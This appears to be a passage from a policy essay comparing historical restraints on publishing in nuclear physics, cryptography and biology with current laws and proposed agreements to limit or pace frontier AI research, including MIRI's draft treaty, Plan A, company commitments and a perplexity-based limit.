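The leaders would meanwhile keep using their best models for AI research, so their lead could grow even if they released nothing. This would make EFF's concern about concentrated power more serious, because the public would lose access to the technology as well as the papers. Independent researchers could not test the models for dangerous behaviour unless the companies invited them. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether executives had done so.

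## Restrictions on publication in nuclear physics, cryptography and biology

Physicists, mathematicians and biologists had to decide whether to publish or withhold their results long before AI developers did. In four cases, letters, official reports and later interviews show who asked for restraint, whom they had to persuade and why the restraint ended.

### Nuclear fission

At the end of 1938, scientists discovered that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, can split a uranium nucleus in two. If each split, or fission, releases more than one neutron, these can split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other.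 Leading British physicists thought, correctly, that the chain reaction he then had in mind would not work, and they found the idea of secrecy in science alien.

In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart describes how Szilard tried again from New York in 1939. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject. He promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own work on fission, but not secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

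The experiment took ingenuity and a powerful source of radiation, and Szilard had to rent radium for his own version. Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were attempting it, but both groups believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey similarly overestimated their chance of being scooped.

The Columbia physicists sent their own papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the journal to delay publication. When the French paper arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. He also expected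 Joliot to give in, since the Americans could read French results without revealing their own.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan that would have protected scientific credit. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, authors would share manuscripts with cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Prominent British physicists backed the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

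Joliot's group replied that the plan was very reasonable but came too late. American press releases had misled them into thinking that a group in Washington had already announced their discovery. They also doubted that everyone would honour a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the margins of Columbia physics. If a rival published first, they might lose funding for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They did not expect manuscripts circulating in four countries to stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. Joliot also believed in open science, but the other reasons concern what other people would do. In the two-laboratory game, a laboratory that would prefer joint delay also publishes because of what it expects the other to do.

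In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which then set up research programmes.

When war broke out that September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American scientists mostly kept publishing, and their government left any censorship to them. Szilard held back a paper on reactor design in February 1940. That spring Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing neutrons down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested hiding the result, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked Fermi to keep it secret.

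German scientists later measured carbon wrongly and gave up on it. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart thinks that publishing the American measurement could conceivably have changed the course of the war. But British and Soviet physicists also neglected carbon, so the secrecy held back America's future allies too.

In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium because they had not seen its connection with fission. Protests over the publication helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a review system. Journals agreed to send fission papers to his committee, which circulated the sensitive ones privately. Breit told editors that he expected to publish these eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the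 committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government participation.

The danger and the scientists were much the same as in 1939, but German troops were now defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. The government later took over the research and the secrecy. According to karvind's *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*, a post summarising a *Physical Review Focus* article, the *Physical Review* did not print the discovery of plutonium until some months after the bombing of Nagasaki. The restraint had therefore lasted more than five years.

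Outsiders could still see that American scientists were hiding something. TIME reported that publishers had adopted voluntary censorship and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because it had too little new research it could print.

### Cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the research in cryptography, the design of codes. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1976 two academic researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Banks and other companies needed such methods to protect the growing amount of information they sent between computers.

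Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes the government's concern that open research might alert foreign governments to weaknesses in their codes, or give them codes that the NSA would struggle to break. It might also expose old American equipment, some of which dated from soon after the Second World War. But businesses needed strong codes to protect against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could also damage national security.

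Cryptography research required mathematicians and ordinary computers, so the government had no scarce material to control, but it had some influence through grants. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that in 1975 the NSA claimed that only it could fund research on codes. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American university science, rejected this but later agreed to let the NSA comment on proposals.

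Officials also used patent law to keep cryptography secret. In 1978 the US Patent Office ordered a computer scientist, George Davida, to keep an encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. It sent a similar order to three engineers in Seattle over a voice scrambler. After protests, the office withdrew both orders within the year.

Export law was the most far-reaching tool. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that a talk inside the United States could count as an export because foreigners might hear it. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the organisers of a conference, warning that its cryptography papers might break this law. The NSA's director denied that the agency was behind the letter, and the conference went ahead. But professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would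 provide legal support if the government prosecuted.

Justice Department lawyers concluded in 1978 that it was unconstitutional to use export rules to stop private researchers from publishing their ideas. Their opinion wasn't binding, and Pierce reports that in 1982 officials used the threat of those rules to force the removal of more than 100 unclassified papers from an optical engineering conference.

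Meanwhile a study group of academics and the NSA's chief lawyer had rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary version. Authors would send the NSA a manuscript when they submitted it to a journal. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, and authors could appeal to a five-member committee or refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

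By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under this system. It raised security concerns about only two, and settled both with the authors. Pierce, however, judges that the system failed, and cites a book on the NSA for the claim that researchers had all but ignored it. Both accounts could be partly true. Wallerstein estimates that the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 is a substantial number. But the Massachusetts Institute of Technology routinely sent its cryptography papers to the NSA anyway, so a few willing institutions may account for many of the 46.

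The NSA worried most about a single "blockbuster" paper slipping through. Authors submitted papers to the agency and the journal at the same time, and MIT's researchers also sent their work to other experts when they sent it to the NSA, so dozens of people might have read a paper by the time the agency found a problem.

Earlier American experience suggests that voluntary censorship works best when it covers little and everyone takes part. Pierce describes a scheme for the press in the First World War that largely failed because publications outside it printed the withheld information. A scheme for businesses in 1954 also achieved little. Compliance was generally good after 1941, when the country was at war and the government issued a narrow list of military information to withhold.

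In the 1990s commerce and the courts weakened the US government's remaining control over cryptography. The internet increased demand for encryption, and Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program that anyone could use. The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish his encryption code abroad. In 1996 a federal court in California ruled in his favour, holding that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled against the government in a similar case, and the government dropped most restrictions on exporting retail and open-source encryption software.

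### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into recombinant DNA and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that harmless bacteria might acquire genes for toxins, cancer or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments, not just publication of the results, until an international conference had assessed the risks. According to TIME's *Doomsday*, these experiments involved animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or drug-resistant.

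Many scientists protested the moratorium, but they waited. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* both report that it was universally observed. Berg had a stake in the moratorium's reputation, and nobody could have confirmed that secret laboratories complied. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme for about two decades after signing the 1972 treaty against such weapons, and Russia acknowledged it only in 1992.

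Laboratories held back even though the materials they needed were not scarce. There seems to be no count of the laboratories that could have done the experiments, but the usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists had used for decades. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* notes that it was easy to grow and needed no exceptional precautions. A laboratory that ignored the letter would have had little trouble starting the experiments. Berg's group had no legal power to stop it and relied on the opinion of colleagues.

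The moratorium was much more limited than an open-ended ban, and the conference met only seven months after the letter, in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers, officials and journalists. They concluded, over the objections of some prominent participants, that the research should resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, issued such guidelines in 1976, and similar bodies in other countries issued their own.

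Waiting seven months did each laboratory little harm as long as its competitors waited too. Berg says scientists also took part because they did not want to leave the rules to others. Commercial pressure was still slight. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Berg doubts that the Asilomar model would work as well on later disputes, which often involve economic self-interest or nearly irreconcilable ethical and religious differences.

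The feared diseases never appeared. Berg writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health. The moratorium is good evidence that scientists can pause research together for a few months, but much weaker evidence that they could contain a real danger, because nobody had to maintain the restraint after learning that the danger was serious.

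### The H5N1 bird-flu papers

H5N1 is a bird-flu virus that rarely infects people but killed more than half of those with a confirmed infection. The true death rate may be lower, because people with mild cases may never see a doctor. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin both submitted papers on making the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use in place of humans. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* reports that the groups had worked independently, so this was a case of multiple discovery.

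The H5N1 experiments required live virus, ferrets and laboratories able to contain a dangerous infection. Few groups had all of these, although 39 influenza researchers later joined a pause in such work. NIH had funded both studies (CIDRAP News, *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, 2012), but the US government had no general policy for such research and first considered the danger when the papers were ready to publish.

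Officials consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 all 23 members recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the details someone would need to repeat the work. The board described the potential harm as unusually large in *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* (Berns and Casadevall, 2012). It could not compel anyone, but the journals and authors agreed. *Science*'s one condition was that the government provide a written plan for giving the details to scientists who needed them.

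In January 2012 the two lead researchers and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible among mammals. A month later the World Health Organization convened 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries, who called for full publication. In March the NSABB considered revised manuscripts and changed its advice. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

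The board's consensus explanation for the reversal was that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. Kawaoka told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that the board had also come to understand the research's value for public health, because viruses already in circulation needed only a few more mutations to spread this way. But Kenneth Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, that redaction had proved impractical because no good international mechanism existed for sending the details to the right people and no agency would take on the job. Another member, Michael Osterholm, criticised how the board had reached its decision.

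American law was of little help, because the United States can't classify Dutch research. Journals can also refuse an official request. In 2005 the US health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a paper about a hypothetical attack on the milk supply, and the journal published it anyway.

The research pause lasted longer than the restriction on the papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that the scientists extended their 60-day pause to a year. They then declared that some countries had met the conditions for restarting and others were close. In February 2013 the US health department introduced rules for funding such experiments, which included a review above the level of the funding agency.

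Accidents at government laboratories led to a second pause, which lasted from October 2014 until 2017. This time the White House stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, except where an agency head judged the work urgently necessary. Officials were now making the decision at the grant proposal stage, before there were any results to leak, rather than after a paper was finished. But Epstein points out that the resulting policies, including the one issued in 2024, cover only government-funded research.

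### How AI compares

The table uses GPT-2's staged release as the AI example because it has the clearest dates.

| Case | Who could do the work | Materials | Who could enforce restraint | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Two groups tried the key experiment in early 1939 | Strong radiation source; uranium | Nobody in 1939; journal editors from 1940, then the government | A few weeks in 1939; over five years from 1940 | Joliot's refusal; later, the end of the war |
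| Cryptography | A few dozen researchers | Ordinary computers | US agencies, through grants, patents and export law | Months for the secrecy orders; review was voluntary | Protest, commercial demand and court rulings |
| Recombinant DNA | No reliable count | Common bacteria and laboratory supplies | Colleagues, then funders | Seven months | Agreed safety rules |
| H5N1 | Two groups had succeeded | Live virus, ferrets and secure laboratories | Journals and funders | Over three months for the papers; a year for the research | Impractical redaction and a lower estimate of the risk; new funding rules |
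| AI | A few companies at the frontier; many more at smaller scale | Many advanced chips for a leading model; few for a small one | Company managers; governments, through chip exports | Six months for GPT-2's weights | Two students' replication |

These cases are not a fair sample of attempts at secrecy, because a secret that holds leaves fewer records. Historians know about Szilard's campaign because it failed publicly and the participants kept their letters. Even then, the early accounts were unreliable. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account from 1945, attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*. Three decades later, Weart used private papers and interviews to trace it to the press releases and the group's doubts about the pact. A method that an AI company has hidden for three years would not appear in the table, so secrecy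 may work more often than the known cases suggest. Unnoticed theft biases the record the other way, because thieves have no reason to reveal that a secret has leaked and it still appears to be safe.

With that caution, the cases offer some support for the idea that restraint works when few people can do the work, when it needs scarce materials, or when the state pays for it. The physicists of 1940 were a small group with shared journals, and health agencies could attach conditions to grants. But no single condition was enough. Two groups failed to agree in 1939 even though their equipment was scarce, and biologists managed to agree in 1974 even though theirs was cheap. In the 1974 letter, leading biologists asked for a short delay, with a conference to follow. In 1939, a junior outsider raised an indefinite delay with Joliot, and Fermi's silence made it look as if the Americans had not agreed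 among themselves.

AI meets the first condition only at the frontier. The few companies there would know who their rivals were and could consult each other as easily as the physicists at Columbia and in Paris could. They would still need to trust one another, even though the closest competitors may be weeks apart in their progress. Below the frontier, there are far too many capable developers for a private understanding.

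Reviewing AI papers would also be harder than reviewing physics or cryptography papers was. In 1940 nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, whereas AI researchers can post a preprint within hours. Wallerstein adds that cryptography had few papers, few of them dangerous, and an agency that understood them. AI now has government testers with technical skill, such as CAISI and AISI, but it also has far more papers. Holtcamp cites a screening of 3,444 NIH progress reports in which reviewers flagged 2.9% for possible misuse. If reviewers flagged the same share of the roughly 650 new computer-science preprints posted each day, they would have about 19 a day to examine closely, whereas the NSA had handled 46 papers in total by 1982. The right share for AI is unknown.

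Governments have less influence over AI through funding because companies pay for the leading research themselves. A rule like the 2014 funding pause would stop some university projects but leave OpenAI and Google free to continue. Companies have a commercial reason for secrecy that the biologists lacked, so they may readily withhold papers. Persuading them to postpone the research itself, as the biologists agreed to do in 1974, is harder.

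The strongest resemblance is between advanced chips and the materials for a nuclear bomb. The basic physics of fission was public by 1939, and weapons design later proved hard to keep secret, even with a law behind it. In 1979 a US court barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on weapons design, but the government dropped the case after someone else published the information. A country that knows the design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which require large facilities to make and which international inspectors try to track. Leading AI models similarly need large numbers of chips that few companies can make, so governments could restrict chips to slow a follower that already knows the method.

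But the compute needed to match a given AI capability shrinks every year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. Followers can also skip training if they obtain a model's weights. Chip controls can therefore delay a competitor at the frontier for longer than they can keep an existing capability rare.

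## Laws and proposed agreements that would limit AI research

A company that voluntarily withholds a result can release it the next day, and its choice doesn't bind its competitors. A law or treaty could bind all of them, but current American and European rules mostly apply to chips and finished models and deliberately exclude research and publication. Proposals that would go further include a draft treaty from MIRI, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, and limits that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI suggested in 2026.

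| Rule or proposal | Status in late 2026 | What it limits | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules | In force | Chips | Published work and fundamental research |
| EU AI Act | In force | Release | Research before release |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Proposal | Research, publication, training and chips | Existing models and narrow applications |
| Plan A | Proposal | Development in large data centres | Publication, which it would require |
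| Anthropic's proposed law | Proposal | Training, release and the use of new models in AI research | Publication |
| OpenAI's common limits | Proposal | Training beyond an agreed capability | Publication |

### Publication under American law

The Export Administration Regulations are the US rules on exporting technology with both civilian and military uses. They do not apply to published, unclassified technology or software, and posting a paper on a public website counts as publishing it. They also exclude fundamental research, which is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no secrecy for commercial or security reasons. Under these rules, a university team can post a new training method on arXiv, or discuss it with a Chinese student beforehand, without a licence.

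A company that keeps a method secret can't rely on either exclusion. If the method is on the government's control list, telling a foreign employee about it counts as an export, even inside the United States. The list generally leaves out methods for training AI models, so this rule affects chip design more than language models.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department tried to add model weights to the list. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion mainly limited how many advanced chips each country could buy, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule largely exempted companies based in the United States and close allies. It also exempted all open weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one. A developer could therefore have published a model's weights freely but would have needed a licence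 to send the same file privately to a foreign customer. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, arguing that it would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with other countries.

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, would be a major obstacle to a US law against publishing AI research. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means forbidding publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban. The Court's earlier decision in *Near v. Minnesota* allowed for exceptions, such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. A paper containing a working method for attacking a power grid might resemble that exception, but a paper on cheaper training probably would not,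 because other people would have to build a model and misuse it before anyone was harmed.

It's less clear whether model weights count as speech. Courts have protected source code partly because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and nobody can read billions of weights that way. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a company can forbid its staff to publish. A funding agency can also attach conditions to its grants.

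### Research and open models under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not require anyone to withhold a paper. It exempts models built solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing on other models before they go on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

The EU AI Act requires companies that release a general-purpose model to document how they built it. It waives most of this documentation for developers who publish the weights and architecture under a free licence, although they must still summarise the training data and have a copyright policy. The waiver does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of these models must test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open.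 They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends.

### A draft treaty that would ban some research

MIRI's proposal would go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think learning to do so could take decades.

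The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would need approval. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, would be prohibited, although it falls below the EU's threshold for additional safety duties. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a declared facility where inspectors could check their use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training on them would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be impractical for prohibited training.

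These limits would weaken as methods improved, which is the main reason for restricting research as well. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the coalition would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years to block the same capabilities. At the 16-fold yearly saving that another MIRI study estimated, the limit would fall to a single chip within a year, and inspectors would then be looking for ordinary computers. A single invention can also cause much of this fall in compute at once. The Transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use.

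The draft restricts research of four kinds:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or dramatically cheaper to train;
- ways to train a model across scattered computers or to evade the compute limits;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal. A division of the treaty's technical body would classify all research in the four categories as either "Controlled", meaning allowed under monitoring, or "Banned". Every member country would have a representative in this division, which could revise the classifications as the field changed. Governments would have to stop anyone in their territory from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research.

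This boundary could be hard to draw. A researcher who finds a more efficient way to make models follow instructions has arguably done both safety work and banned research. Scientists would have to ask the division before starting many projects, and officials who feared missing something dangerous would have reason to say no.

To enforce the ban, each country would set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in nearby fields, punishes violations and provides a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors would check that approved training runs use only approved methods, and would treat an unfamiliar algorithm as evidence of banned research.

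Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. A determined intelligence service could probably follow many of them. But Scher and colleagues concede that it would be much harder to find a few people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary hardware. By their higher estimate, tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

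The draft lets countries request an inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own laboratories. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their own intelligence services and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

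Scher and colleagues cite American precedents for secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone creates it, unless the government decides otherwise. They acknowledge that the Supreme Court never ruled on whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its case against the magazine *The Progressive*. A treaty would not solve this problem, because treaties can't override constitutional rights. They also cite the arms-export rules on cryptography, but these are a poor precedent for a lasting ban because protest, commerce and the courts gradually weakened them.

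A more basic objection is that banning research is a bad way to govern science. Scher and colleagues agree that it normally is, but argue that compute limits would soon fail without a ban. Their argument is sound if the goal is to keep AI capabilities from advancing. If the goal is only a delay of two or three years, compute limits alone could achieve it, without punishing anyone for teaching or publishing.

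A shorter pause, during which AI systems did much of the safety research, might also have fewer drawbacks. But early systems may be unable to solve the hardest safety problems, and systems that can solve them may already be dangerous. This objection is plausible, but it depends on how difficult alignment is, which Scher and colleagues say is uncertain.

Another weakness of the draft is that it lets chip production continue under monitoring. In Gan's formal model, growing compute eventually makes an agreement unsustainable. The ban on better chip designs would slow this growth but not stop it. Destroying chips would give inspectors more time, but Scher and colleagues reject this because people would lose the safe uses of existing AI.

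They do not expect governments to adopt the treaty soon. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. If China joined but nobody enforced the treaty elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

### Plan A would slow development and publish the research

The AI Futures Project also wants an agreement with China but favours transparency over secrecy. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint regulatory regime with China as essential to the plan. In their summary of an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe about a decade of slower, transparent development instead of a race.

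Unlike MIRI's draft, Plan A would let some frontier development continue. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that the treaty would still advance research on aligning and controlling AI. Researchers can learn only so much about dangerous systems from weak ones, so *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that five years of slow progress, with heavy spending on safety and experiments on the right kind of system, could reduce the danger more than a ten-year pause that began too early.

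Plan A would make ideas completely open to the public. A researcher who found a much better training method would violate Plan A by hiding it, whereas MIRI's draft would make publishing it illegal. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* suggests in its subtitle that openness would let people find out what is frightening and stop doing it. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* adds that openness would let many companies and countries get close to the frontier, so that no small group could gain a temporary monopoly on superintelligence.

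Openness would also make cheating easier to recognise, because if every legitimate project published its methods, any secret project would be suspicious, whatever it was working on. Under MIRI's proposal, by contrast, inspectors would have to distinguish secret banned research from research that companies keep private for ordinary reasons.

But published methods would also reach people outside the agreement. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* argues instead that only vetted people should be allowed to learn dangerous methods, after signing documents acknowledging that spreading them is a serious crime. The commenter accepts that this would drastically slow AI research and considers the slowdown most of the benefit.

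Plan A therefore depends more on controlling data centres, which gets harder as published methods reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs. A reply in the same discussion says that the plan's creators expect the treaty to collapse eventually. If it did, every country would start the new race with the same published methods. That would be safer than a race led by one secretive company if safety research had advanced enough by then, and more dangerous if it hadn't.

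### What companies promised in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic raised the idea of a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development. Scientific American reports that the company offered few specifics beyond a comparison with nuclear-missile treaties. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he did not think Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown.

Employees then put pressure on their own companies. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed Pacing the Frontier, a public statement for staff of frontier AI companies, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The signatories included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google; 267 signed anonymously. "Pacing" meant something weaker than a pause. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (thezvi) quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compared a pause to braking and pacing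 to not fitting a rocket engine to the car.

Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
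3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed on its own only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything by itself but would let others verify a promise to slow down. Amodei also said he had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

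On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It does not limit training or research. Trump described it as morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

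Amodei (2026) went further in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, calling for American legislation with mandatory risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also let authorities block the training or release of a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He still rejected a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

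He also proposes a speed limit on AI that helps to build its successors. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) says that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version.

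A wait like this hardly matters while progress is slow but becomes a real limit if progress speeds up. Suppose each model takes four months to build with the help of the previous one. A 14-day wait would make this cycle 12% longer. If AI shortened the cycle to two weeks, the same wait would halve the speed, and a 60-day wait would cut it to about a fifth. However fast the research became, a developer could complete at most 26 cycles a year with a 14-day wait and six with a 60-day wait. Research would still continue during the wait, because developers could keep using older models.

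Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fits Epoch AI's data, in which the leaders are sometimes only weeks apart. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the delay.

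The delay did not visibly trouble investors. Anthropic had completed a record stock-market flotation 11 days earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. The delay also did not bind other companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. OpenAI argued for common limits in *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as the essay. According to Diario TI, OpenAI complained that a laboratory that slows down alone can't tell whether the others are doing the same.

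### A limit based on perplexity

Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested in a post for the company that developers agree on limits measured partly by perplexity. He also published OpenAI's own figures.

Perplexity, the score on which a student's copy of GPT-2 did so badly, is lower the better a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model reads the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the correct tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

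log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

Suppose the model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Their product is 0.1, which has a natural logarithm of −2.30. Dividing by three and removing the minus sign gives 0.77. The perplexity is *e*^0.77, or about 2.2, so the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures this on its own code. The last column below converts each figure into the geometric mean probability that the model gives the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

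| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small changes in prediction have therefore accompanied very large changes in what the models can do. Nobody knew in advance which capability would appear at which level, and Pachocki says he doesn't know which will appear in the next range. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it. One such requirement is a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning, which developers currently rely on.

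Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on perplexity wouldn't need constant revision as methods improve, because better methods usually lower a model's perplexity. Developers also track perplexity during training and can predict it fairly well from scaling laws, so they could stop before crossing a limit.

Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. A competitor can now see how quickly OpenAI's base models are improving and roughly how good a base model must be to solve open problems in mathematics, but it still has to work out how to build one. Publishing the figures also makes it easier for others to publish theirs, and nobody could check whether laboratories were keeping to a common limit without such figures. In the two-laboratory game, a trustworthy number would make waiting less risky.

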